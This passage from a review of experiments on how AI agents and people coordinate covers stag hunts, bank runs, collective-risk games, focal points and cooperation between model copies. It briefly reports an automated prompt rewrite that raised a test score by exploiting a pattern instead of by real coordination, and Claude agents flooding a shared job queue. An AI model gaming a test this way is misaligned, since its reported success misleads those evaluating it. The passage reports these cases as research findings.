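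Fable's low rates could reflect doubt about its partner or reluctance to give up reward. A second experiment removed the doubt by using scripted partners that always did their part, so a query was certain to bring team success. Malenfant varied the query cost and the agent's share of the team reward over 3,015 decisions per model. Sol never queried when its share was just below the break-even point and always queried when it was just above. Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lost it reward, although it had correctly identified the option with the higher reward in every comprehension check. In some of their explanations, Fable and Opus said they accepted the loss to protect the other agent.

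The same model that hardly ever queried alongside an uncertain partner nearly always queried alongside a reliable one. Doubt about the partner could plausibly explain this, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including how they divided the team reward.

### Learning by trial and error, and reasoning

A bank run is a stag hunt with many players, in which leaving money in the bank corresponds to joining the hunt. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game about an investment fund to compare two kinds of AI agent. Of the fund's 50 investors, 30 must each decide whether to redeem a share now for a guaranteed payoff of 1, or stay. If everyone stays, each of them gets 2θ, where θ is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. Staying pays less when others redeem, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them.

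In the language-model tests with the highest selling cost and θ at 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if the other 29 all stay and 0.62 if they all redeem. If those 29 act together, staying has the higher expected payoff only when the investor believes the probability that they will stay is above 0.38 / (0.20 + 0.38), or about 0.66.

The first kind of agent used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each agent keeps a running score for each action at every level of θ. It usually takes the action with the higher score, but sometimes tries one at random. It has no beliefs about other investors and reads no text. In 25 runs of 500,000 rounds, groups of 30 agents settled on the risk-dominant action at each level of θ, including levels where staying and redeeming are both equilibria.

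That result no longer held when the fund paid those who stayed either the full return or nothing, with the same average as before. The learners then redeemed over a much wider range of θ, including levels where staying was better on average whatever the others did. A single learner with nobody to coordinate with behaved much the same way, so the extra redemptions came from how Q-learning handles unlucky results, not from strategic uncertainty.

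The second kind of agent was a language model, either GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini, both now several generations old. The prompt included the payoff formula. With no history to learn from, o3-mini switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.51 when the selling cost was low. When the cost was high, it began to switch at about 0.60, and some agents still redeemed at a θ of up to 0.85. These switching points are close to the risk-dominant ones, so the model reached in one step roughly the same points the learners had reached through experience. The language models behaved the same whether the fund paid out smoothly or all-or-nothing.

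Anand and colleagues conclude that when the selling cost was low, language models came close to the efficient outcome and did better than the Q-learners. This was an easy test because, at the lowest cost, staying and redeeming are both equilibria only when θ is between 0.50 and about 0.54, so better coordination could have prevented a run only in that narrow range. The high-cost case is more informative, and the models did no better than the risk-dominant outcome there.

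### Contributions that ignore the stakes

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) uses the collective-risk game, designed to study climate cooperation, to test whether models respond to the stakes at all. Six agents start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. They send no messages but see what everyone has contributed. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a known probability, called the risk, that a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings.

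A fair share of the target is 20 units. To simplify, suppose each agent decides at the start whether to give 20 or nothing. Giving 20 then has the higher expected payoff only if the agent believes the probability that all five others will contribute is above (1 − risk) / risk.

| Risk | Threshold for all five others contributing | Probability needed from each, if they decide independently |
|---|---|---|
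| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

When the risk is below 0.5, no one contributes in any equilibrium, and the group does best by giving nothing. The selection problem arises only above 0.5, where giving nothing and meeting the target exactly are both equilibria.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all six seats held the same model, four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every risk above zero. They gave about as much at a risk of 0.1, where contributing made no sense for the agent or the group, as at 0.9, where it looks like successful coordination on the better equilibrium. Four of the five even contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to prevent. Human groups, by contrast, mostly reach the target only when the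 risk is high.

The standard prompt may have encouraged this. It called the pool a "climate account", told the group it must reach the target, never stated the agent's own goal, and twice hinted at an equal split. Replacing the loaded phrases with neutral ones did not change the pattern. Telling agents that only their own final payoff mattered reduced contributions at zero risk for most models, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

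Several models contributed the same amount in the game as the risk changed, even though they could do the arithmetic. In separate calls, the researchers asked which paid more on average, contributing throughout and reaching the target or giving nothing and missing it. These models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed. The models also adapted poorly to scripted partners. The best response to five partners who never contribute, or five who always give the maximum, is to give nothing, but no model did so consistently.

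An agent that joins out of habit is a good partner in a stag hunt, since others can count on it. But people may not expect AI to be reliable in this way. In a 2026 experiment by Kube and co-authors, people lowered their effort just from learning that others might use AI. A designer who makes agents more willing to join will gain less if the other participants do not believe the agents are more willing.

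### Separating calculation, recall and wording

The experiments don't support a single account of how language models choose. Sol and o3-mini changed their choices with the payoffs, most models in the collective-risk game did not, and Llama 3.3 70B changed its choices with the presentation. These differences probably come partly from the models and partly from the tasks. The fund prompt stated a formula and asked for one decision, which encourages calculation far more than ten rounds of payments into a climate account do.

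A high rate of joining in one game is weak evidence for any of the explanations. Varying the payoffs while keeping the text fixed is more informative, especially if the agent gains nothing by joining in some cases, such as when the risk is zero. An agent that still joins in those cases is not weighing its own risk. It may be following a habit or trying to help others. Huynh and colleagues could partly tell these apart because contributions at zero risk help nobody. Separate questions about the payoffs then show whether an agent misunderstood the game or understood it and acted for another reason.

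Recall is harder to rule out, because a model can still recognise familiar payoffs when neutral labels hide the name of the game. A better test would keep a well-known story and change one number so that the usual answer becomes wrong, as happens between versions 2 and 3 of the running example.

Malenfant applied the same idea to a pattern that agents had picked up during the experiment. An automated method rewrote Muse Spark 1.1's prompt to raise its score, and team success rose from 22.2% to 100%. The new prompt relied on the best-looking option always being the unsafe one. The agents had not become better at helping each other, since their query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when Malenfant reversed it. The success rate alone would have given the false impression that the agents had learned to coordinate.

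A direct test of the threshold belief would also need to measure the belief by asking each agent, before it chooses, how likely its partner is to join. An agent that puts that chance at 70% and calculates its own expected payoff should join in version 1 and hold back in version 2.

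## How can agents coordinate in silence by choosing what stands out?

In pure matching problems, such as agreeing on a data format, the payoffs don't favour one match over another. People still match far more often than they would by chance, usually because one option stands out and each person expects the other to notice it too. Schelling called such an option a focal point in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

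The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) retells Schelling's best-known question: where and when would you try to meet a stranger in a city the next day if neither of you could contact the other? For New York, the most common answer among the students he asked was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. In another of his puzzles, two separated parachutists had copies of the same map, which showed many buildings but only one bridge, and most people chose the bridge.

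Meeting at Grand Central has no higher payoff than meeting anywhere else, so payoff dominance and risk dominance can't explain these answers. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker case, in which two agents each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. Renaming the numbers wouldn't change the payoffs, so a theory that uses only payoffs must treat all 100 alike and can't improve on a random choice, which has a 1% chance of success. People tend to choose 1, 50 or 100. Even if they split evenly among those three, they would match a third of the time.

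### Guessing, following a rule, and describing the options

In level-k theory, a level-0 player picks whatever appeals most, without trying to match anyone. A level-1 player guesses what level-0 players will pick and chooses that, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. (Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but each player expects a mixture of the lower levels.) On this view, Grand Central is focal because some people would name it unprompted and others expect them to.

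In team reasoning, each player asks which rule would serve both of them best if both followed it, then follows that rule without first predicting what the other will do. "Take the odd one out" is a good rule when one option plainly differs from the rest, even if hardly anyone would choose that option for its own sake. Van Damme and Carlsson objected to a similar step in the stag hunt because it treats separate agents as one. The objection is weaker in pure matching. If the partner ignores the rule and chooses at random, an agent does no worse by following it than by choosing anything else, whereas an agent that hunts stag alone can lose everything.

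Either way, players can use only the features they notice. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden built theories of focal points around this fact. Suppose two agents must each put a file in one of ten folders, and both want to choose the same one. Eight are blue and two are red, and one of the blue ones is dated 29 February. Both agents notice the colours. If they think only about colour, the best rule is to pick a red folder at random, and they match half the time. The leap-day folder is unique, so they could always match by choosing it if both were sure to notice the date.

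Suppose each agent independently notices the leap-day folder with probability v and uses the rule "take the leap-day folder if you notice it, otherwise a red one". They then match with probability v² + (1 − v)²/2, which is better than the one-half chance from both picking a red folder at random only when v is above 2/3. At v = 0.5 the rule succeeds just 37.5% of the time, so even two agents that have both noticed the date may do better to ignore it. A feature helps agents coordinate only if few options share it and both agents are likely to notice it, and agents that can't inspect each other have to guess how likely the other is to notice.

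### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually score a group with the coordination index, which is the probability that two different members, drawn at random, chose the same option. If n agents choose and m_j of them choose option j, the index is the sum of m_j(m_j − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1).

Suppose ten agents choose among three options and split 6, 3 and 1. The sum is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36, and n(n − 1) is 90, so the index is 0.4. Multiplying it by the number of options gives the normalised index, 1.2. A normalised value of 1 means that the agents match about as often as random choosers would. The maximum is the number of options, reached when everyone chooses the same one. The index does not measure which option a group favours, so two groups can both score highly and never match each other.

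### What people do when asked to match

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, developed a way to separate what people like from what they expect others to like. They asked some people to pick any answer to a question, and asked others to guess what someone had picked or to give the same answer as a partner. People who tried to match their partner succeeded much more often than chance would predict.

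Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used the same three instructions ("pick", "guess" and "coordinate") to test level-k reasoning against team reasoning. Under level-k reasoning, people coordinate by predicting what others would pick, so their answers under "coordinate" should look much like their answers under "guess". Under team reasoning, people can coordinate on an option that few people pick and few expect others to pick.

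The two experiments took place in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with about 50 participants each. In Amsterdam, one question offered Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% of guesses were for Mannheim, the one city that is not a capital, but 44% of people chose it when they had to coordinate. In Nottingham, a similar question offered Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. 51% guessed Paris and 61% chose it to coordinate, so being the only non-capital did little to attract people to Calais.

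The averages show the same pattern. In Amsterdam the normalised index rose from 1.27 under "guess" to 1.85 under "coordinate", but in Nottingham only from 1.98 to 2.18. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that the Amsterdam experiment strongly supports team reasoning and the Nottingham experiment supports cognitive hierarchy theory. They took this as a sign of skill, since each group had mostly settled on one way of thinking that worked. But strangers from different groups may fail to coordinate. Someone who had learned in Amsterdam to look for the odd one out would have gone to Calais while most of Nottingham went to Paris.

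People also fail to use focal points that they can recognise. In Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (2024), students in San Diego shuffled three cards, so that the order could not guide them, and won $5 if they and a partner chose the same one. When the cards named two obscure presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin. With Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, the choices split almost evenly and the normalised index was 0.98, no better than chance. Yet 92% of other students chose Shanghai when asked to find the option that differed from the rest. Gneezy and Rottenstreich argue that famous options lead people to guess what others will like, even when such guesses cannot single out an answer and a simple rule could.

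### A small difference in payoffs

In all of these questions, players earned the same amount whichever answer they matched on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that prominent labels help players coordinate much less when the players differ even slightly in which match they prefer.

In one game run by Crawford and colleagues, two people chose X or Y and each won $5 if they matched. X was the natural choice, and 76% took it, which gives two random players a 64% chance of matching. The researchers then changed the prizes so that matching on X paid player 1 $5 and player 2 $6, with the amounts reversed for Y. Now 33% of first players and 61% of second players chose X. Most people chose the option that would pay them more if they matched, and the chance of matching fell to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected if both chose at random. In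 the most extreme games, a difference of about 2% between the two players' prizes was enough to push matching below the random rate.

Raising the stakes doesn't seem to help. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) had 288 students each make a single decision in a similar game with the letters A and B.

| Prize for matching | Chance of matching, equal prizes | Chance of matching, unequal prizes |
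|---|---|---|
| About £0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| About £5 | 72% | 50% |
| About £15 | 96% | 50% |

When the prizes were equal, people relied on the label more at the highest stakes. When the prizes were unequal (£15 and £18 at the top level), they matched at the rate expected from random choice, whatever the stakes. Each cell had only 48 students, but the pattern is hard to explain as noise.

Crawford and colleagues explain their results with a version of level-k theory in which players look at their own payoffs first and use the label only to break ties. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal prizes make people think less like a team. These accounts are hard to tell apart in games with two options, so Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, used games with three equilibria, two of which are mirror images of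 each other. Suppose the mirror-image equilibria each pay both players 10 and the third pays both 9. Players reasoning as a team should choose the third, because nothing distinguishes the other two and choosing between them at random would yield 5 on average. Faillo and colleagues found that people were less likely to reason as a team when the mirror-image equilibria paid both players more than the third, as here, and more likely to when the third divided the payoffs more equally than the other two.

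### Putting the same questions to language models

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, 14 from each city, to more than 20 models. Their main analysis covers seven with published weights: three Llama models with 70 billion parameters (versions 3, 3.1 and 3.3), two Qwen models with 72 billion (versions 2 and 2.5), and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. All seven are well behind current models. The researchers also tested GPT 5.4 and two Gemini models as a supplement. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orderings of the options.

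The table gives the average normalised index. For each model family, the researchers merged the answers of its members before computing it.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
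| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models look at least as good as people almost everywhere. But Aharon and colleagues also pooled all seven models, which is closer to a meeting of strangers than pooling related models is. In that comparison, people still did worse than the models under "pick" but clearly did better in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate".

In the "pick" rows, where nobody is trying to match, people's choices scatter according to taste, but the models already agree with each other. Asking people to coordinate raised their index by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. The increases were 0.22 and 0.29 for the Llama models, and 0.15 in both cities for Qwen. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from habits they share whether or not they are trying to coordinate.

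One such habit is choosing the first option on the list. A model that always did this would give 30 identical answers for each of the three orderings. If each ordering began with a different option, the coordination index over all 90 answers would be 3 × 30 × 29 / (90 × 89), or about 0.33. With five options, that is a normalised index of about 1.6, which is higher than people's "guess" score in Amsterdam, even though the model would have ignored what the options were. Aharon and colleagues did find models choosing by position, so this habit may explain part of the agreement in the table. That part would disappear if two agents received the same options in different orders.

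Aharon and colleagues ran the GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that more effort did not reliably raise the index and sometimes lowered it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments but still took the first option. The lack of improvement makes some sense, because a longer search turns up more ways in which an option is special, and the partner may not have found the same ones. In the folder example, an agent might notice the date without knowing whether the other agent has noticed it too.

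### Saturday night, Florida and the only prime number

The largest gaps between people and models come from a few of the Nottingham questions. When the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option was listed first. When the options were prizes of champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, nearly all the people trying to match chose money, for an index of 4.33 out of a possible 5. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71.

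Another question listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Most people guessed 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. This rule does pick out a unique option, and two agents that both thought of it would match every time, but few people would think of it.

Aharon and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. One recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. Another listed four properties that can make an option focal, such as being the only one of its kind or lying at the centre or the extreme of a range. Neither had much effect when the researchers pooled the models, but the third, which they call the "culture" prompt, did. For the Nottingham questions, it told the model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham, and that it should decide based on what the two of them would like to do or have. In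 Nottingham under "coordinate", the index rose from 2.50 to 2.66 for Llama and from 2.14 to 2.31 for Qwen, both above the human score of 2.18. In Amsterdam, Qwen's rose from 1.92 to 2.80.

The culture prompt worked almost perfectly on the Saturday-night question, with an index of 4.74, but had no effect on the Florida question. At high reasoning effort it could also backfire. GPT-oss-120B often answered the question about years with 1978, when the football club Nottingham Forest won the league, and chose red from a list of colours because it is the club's colour. The prompt asked for a typical partner, but these are answers a keen local historian might give.

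The original prompts told models that their partner was another language model. The culture prompt changed both the partner and the place, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. It also gave the models information that an agent meeting a stranger may lack, such as that the partner comes from Nottingham.

### Dividing disks on a board

The Bargaining Table tests whether a focal point can work when the players' interests partly conflict. Two players occupy squares on a 9 × 9 board scattered with disks of different values. Each player assigns every disk to one player or the other without communicating. If they agree about a disk, the player they assigned it to gets its value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of its value. Every complete agreement is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who doesn't get a disk would lose value by contesting it. With five disks there are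 32 such equilibria, and each player prefers a different one.

One rule that stands out from the board's layout is to give each disk to the nearer player. In the first game of the set, one player sits at row 6, column 2 and the other at row 6, column 9. The rule gives the first player two disks worth 3 each and the second player disks worth 3, 1 and 2. Each player's disks total 6, and the even split may add to the rule's appeal.

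Aharon and colleagues paired the GPT-oss models' choices with those university students had made in an earlier study, and added up each pair's combined payoffs over ten games. Pairs of students earned about 51 points. A student and a language model earned about 61, and a student and a simple program that follows the nearest-player rule earned between 66 and 76, depending on which seat the program took. Two players who each claimed every disk would have lost about 42.

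The larger model mainly benefited its partner. Under the plain prompt, GPT-oss-120B and GPT-oss-20B each earned about 28.5 points, but the student's total was 32.0 with the larger model and 18.8 with the smaller one. Telling GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff lowered its score slightly, to 27.3. Reasoning effort again made no consistent difference.

Crawford and colleagues found that labels fail when interests differ, but their labels were arbitrary. The position of a disk on the Bargaining Table suggests who should have it, while the letter X doesn't suggest who should get the extra dollar. A cue that also settles who gets what probably works better than an arbitrary one when payoffs differ. Neither experiment was designed to test this, and the students on the Bargaining Table left many points unclaimed.

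Aharon and colleagues also asked models to predict where missing hikers were found, using maps of 65 real incidents. When the hiker had been near a prominent feature, prompts about landmarks and human movement cut the average error of 2.6 to 3.1 kilometres by about 170 to 200 metres. Across all 65 incidents, the best prompt cut the error by only 11 metres. The hikers were not trying to match the searcher's guess, so this is evidence about predicting people more than about coordinating with them.

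### What stands out to a model may not stand out to a person

A group of models can match each other as well as people do and still be poor partners for people. On the Florida question, the prompt that recommended an option unlike the others led the models to choose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. Their index under "coordinate" was 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88. But people had mostly chosen Florida, so a person paired with a model that chose Ontario would usually have won nothing. On the prize question, the same prompt pushed models towards "win nothing", which also stood out from the other options.

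Aharon and colleagues measured the problem by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B and comparing the mixed group's index with that of people alone. Under "coordinate" with the plain prompt, mixing lowered the index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. People alone scored 2.18 in Nottingham, so the mixed index there was about 1.3. In an evenly mixed group, about a quarter of pairs are two people, a quarter are two models, and half are one of each. If pairs of people score 2.18 and pairs of models do at least as well as chance, the human–model pairs can score no more than about 1.03. A person and a model therefore matched about as often as if one of them had chosen at random, and perhaps less often.

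This is partly because the prompt led the model to treat its partner as another model, which gave it no reason to answer as a person would. When the culture prompt said that the partner was human, mixing lowered the index by only 0.09 in Amsterdam but by 0.49 in Nottingham. Telling the model that its partner was a person from Nottingham closed less than half of the gap there.

Some of the remaining difference may come from experience. People in Nottingham have spent Saturday nights there and have a fair idea of how their neighbours spend them, while a model has only text about such things and habits from training that no person shares. The human answers also date from 2010 or earlier and came from about 50 people in each city, so a model that learned to match them exactly might still fail to match the choices of a teenager from Nottingham today.

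## Is it easier to coordinate with a copy than with a stranger?

In version 3, the prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns more by holding back, whatever its partner does. But suppose that A's partner, B, is an exact copy of A, with the same model, instructions and information. Any reasoning that leads A to join or hold back will lead B to do the same. The outcomes worth 14 and 0 cannot occur, because they require the two agents to choose differently. A therefore gets 10 if it joins and 6 if it holds back, which suggests that it should join.

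In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) made this argument about people and called those who reason this way superrational. He compared their reasoning to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reason alone settles what to do in a symmetric game, all good reasoners will do the same thing, so each should pick the action that gives the best result if everyone takes it.

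Hofstadter tried the game on 20 friends, each of whom made one choice that applied against all 19 others. In each pairing, both players earned $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six cooperators earned $15 each. Had all 20 cooperated, each would have earned $57.

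### The causal objection

One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the decision but could not ignore the fact that his choice would not affect anyone else's. If the other choices are already fixed, defecting always pays more. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, in which the value of an action depends only on what it causes.

Hofstadter replied by imagining sealed envelopes that contain other people's answers to the division problem. If you notice that you wrote 49 when you should have written 39, correcting your answer doesn't change theirs, but it should change what you expect theirs to be. In the same way, A's choice can be evidence about what its copy chose without causing it. Under evidential decision theory, an agent counts such evidence when comparing actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formalizes this idea with an agent that models itself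 as part of the world it predicts and uses its own plans to predict similar agents, so cooperating with a twin can be an equilibrium.

The reply doesn't settle the dispute, because a causal decision theorist can agree that the envelope probably matches A's choice and still point out that A would have earned more by holding back, whatever the envelope contained. The disagreement matters less in a stag hunt. If A expects to join and knows that B is its copy, it expects B to join too, and then joining is best on either theory. Causal reasoning alone would equally support both agents holding back, whereas evidential reasoning supports only joining.

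### How alike is alike enough?

Even agents that run on the same model may have different instructions, tools or histories. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for agents that are only partly alike. From agent A's point of view, if A switched its choice, agent B would switch too with probability b and keep its original choice with probability 1 − b.

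In version 3, if both agents are joining and A switches to holding back, A gets 6 with probability b and 14 otherwise, an average of 14 − 8b. This is no better than the 10 it already had once b reaches 0.5. If both are holding back and A switches to joining, A gets 10 with probability b and nothing otherwise, an average of 10b, which is better than 6 when b is above 0.6. Both holding back is therefore the only equilibrium when b is below 0.5, and both joining is the only one when b is above 0.6. Between these values, either outcome is an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt.

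In versions 1 and 2, joining is an equilibrium at any b, but holding back is no longer an equilibrium when b is above 0.6. Enough similarity between agents would therefore solve the selection problem, but only if they accept evidential reasoning.

Kundu and colleagues then told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, using scores from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten answers, then went back to defecting as the score rose further.

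In their written reasoning, the models mostly considered their own payoff and rarely the pair's. Some treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice as them, and usually assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. A few assumed that the partner would otherwise do the opposite of what they did. In version 3, joining is better above a score of 60% under the first assumption but only above about 78% under the second, so two agents that both see a score of 70% could disagree about whether to join.

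### Likeness that nobody can check

Agents that cannot verify each other's intentions usually cannot verify how similar they are either. In version 3, an agent that passes for a copy and then holds back can earn 14.

The models in the experiment by Kundu and colleagues were easily influenced by the scores. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that the prompt described as coming from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified these scores as meaningless, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

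Letting agents judge their own similarity didn't fix this. When models read another model's answers and reasoning, they rated it as highly similar to themselves, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that the models often answered differently. Scores based on how often their answers agreed on that exam led to defection almost every time, while the models' own ratings led to a good deal of cooperation, even though the answers did not support those ratings.

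Simply telling a model that it is playing itself has less predictable effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a 20-round game for two players. Each player received 10 points per round and could put some into a shared pool, which grew by 60% and was split equally, so a player got back only 0.8 points for each point they contributed. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The researchers told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself.

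When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, the claim that they were playing themselves lowered GPT-4o's average contribution by about 2.3 points and Qwen3's by 2.8. When both had instructions to maximise their own payoff, the claim raised contributions by about 3.0 and 2.6 points. With reworded prompts and no reminders of the opponent's name, no average difference exceeded 1.3 points. In groups of four real copies, Sonnet 4 with the collective instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told that it was playing itself, but GPT-4o showed no significant change. These models are old, and the mixed results suggest that the name alone doesn't reliably trigger superrational reasoning.

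### When agents need to differ

Copies have an advantage in pure matching tasks, and explaining it requires no decision theory. Two deterministic copies with identical inputs will always choose the same option, which also means they will always fail at a task that rewards them for choosing different options.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured both effects with 12 open-ended questions, such as "name any city in the world". In November 2025, they asked 301 people and 16 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Some participants could give any answer, some had to match a partner's answer, and some had to differ from it. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer, with each model paired with a copy of itself.

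| Task | People | Models with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match | 31% | 72% |
| Differ | 4% | 27% |

The models adjusted to the task, so habit alone does not explain their agreement. They answered 1 5.8% of the time when any number would do and 78.8% of the time when they had to match. But they adjusted too little when they had to differ, and Gemma 3 27B still gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time.

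Telling models that they faced an identical copy changed their written reasoning but hardly changed how often they agreed. Asking them to list many valid answers and then pick one at random helped them choose different answers. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also helped with this but made it harder for them to choose the same one.

Hofstadter had noticed the same problem in a puzzle where 20 people could each claim a prize, but a claim would succeed only if nobody else made one. If all 20 reason alike and none of them randomizes, either everyone claims or nobody does. The best shared rule is to claim with probability 1/20, which produces exactly one claimant about 38% of the time. Copies that need to act differently therefore need private randomness or some other difference between them, such as a number that assigns each its turn.

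Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two coordination failures among groups of Claude agents. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents came online at once, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a new branch of the code. In another test, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million job requests. Any one agent might have gained by submitting requests more often, but the gain disappeared when they all did.

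Similarity didn't guarantee a good outcome in a prisoner's dilemma either. In a repeated version with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Hofstadter's premise held, since the agents chose alike, but they chose the worse of the two shared outcomes. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. It suggests that a central forum where agents agree on protocols might help.

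### Private conventions

Agents trained separately can have trouble coordinating with each other. In self-play, a learning algorithm controls both players and improves their strategies together over many games. The players can come to rely on signals that work only because both learned them in the same training run.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine, because they can then get 1 every time. But a separately trained agent may have settled on a different one, so two such strangers match only one time in nine and get about 0.11 on average.

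Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a new partner without any practice together. Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' training method for it, randomly relabels everything that can be relabelled without changing the game. During training, one player's "lever 3" may be the other's "lever 7", so an agent that aims for one of the nine earns only 0.11 even in training. The tenth lever is unique, so it keeps its label, and aiming for it earns 0.9. Two agents trained separately with this method will both pull it. In Faillo and colleagues' three-equilibrium games, people faced a similar choice between a slightly worse option that was unique and better ones that nothing distinguished.

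Hu and colleagues also tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other limited hints. The maximum score is 25. The card colours are interchangeable, so the method shuffled them during training. The researchers also trained some agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
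|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Self-play with both | 24.1 | 22.1 |

One self-play agent used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another training run took it to mean "play your second card". This mismatch didn't show up in their scores with their own training partners. The extra task improved play with strangers slightly more than Other-Play did, perhaps because it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards instead of on private codes. In a small test, 20 board-game players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

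Other-Play has two known limits. Someone has to tell the algorithm which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and it can leave ties between incompatible strategies, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021). Suppose there are three levers, two worth 1 and one worth 0.5. Aiming for either of the first two scores 0.5 on average under relabelling, and so does pulling the third. Two strangers who break this tie differently never match. Treutlein and colleagues proved that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem. But such a rule is an arbitrary agreement between strangers, which the research was meant to avoid, so they concluded that the formal version did not capture what researchers wanted.

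Language models from different developers are less like strangers than two Hanabi agents, because their training texts overlap. The models can also use labels that Other-Play ignores, such as city names. When Ballestero and colleagues paired different models, the models gave the same answer 36% of the time without any reason to match, less often than copies but much more often than people. Different models were also better than people at matching and worse at differing, though by smaller margins than copies were.

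*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, in games such as guessing a partner's secret word from a one-word hint. Similar models cooperated better. An agent might therefore use its own plans to predict what an unfamiliar partner will do, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes, if it can tell how similar the partner is.

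### How a population settles on a convention

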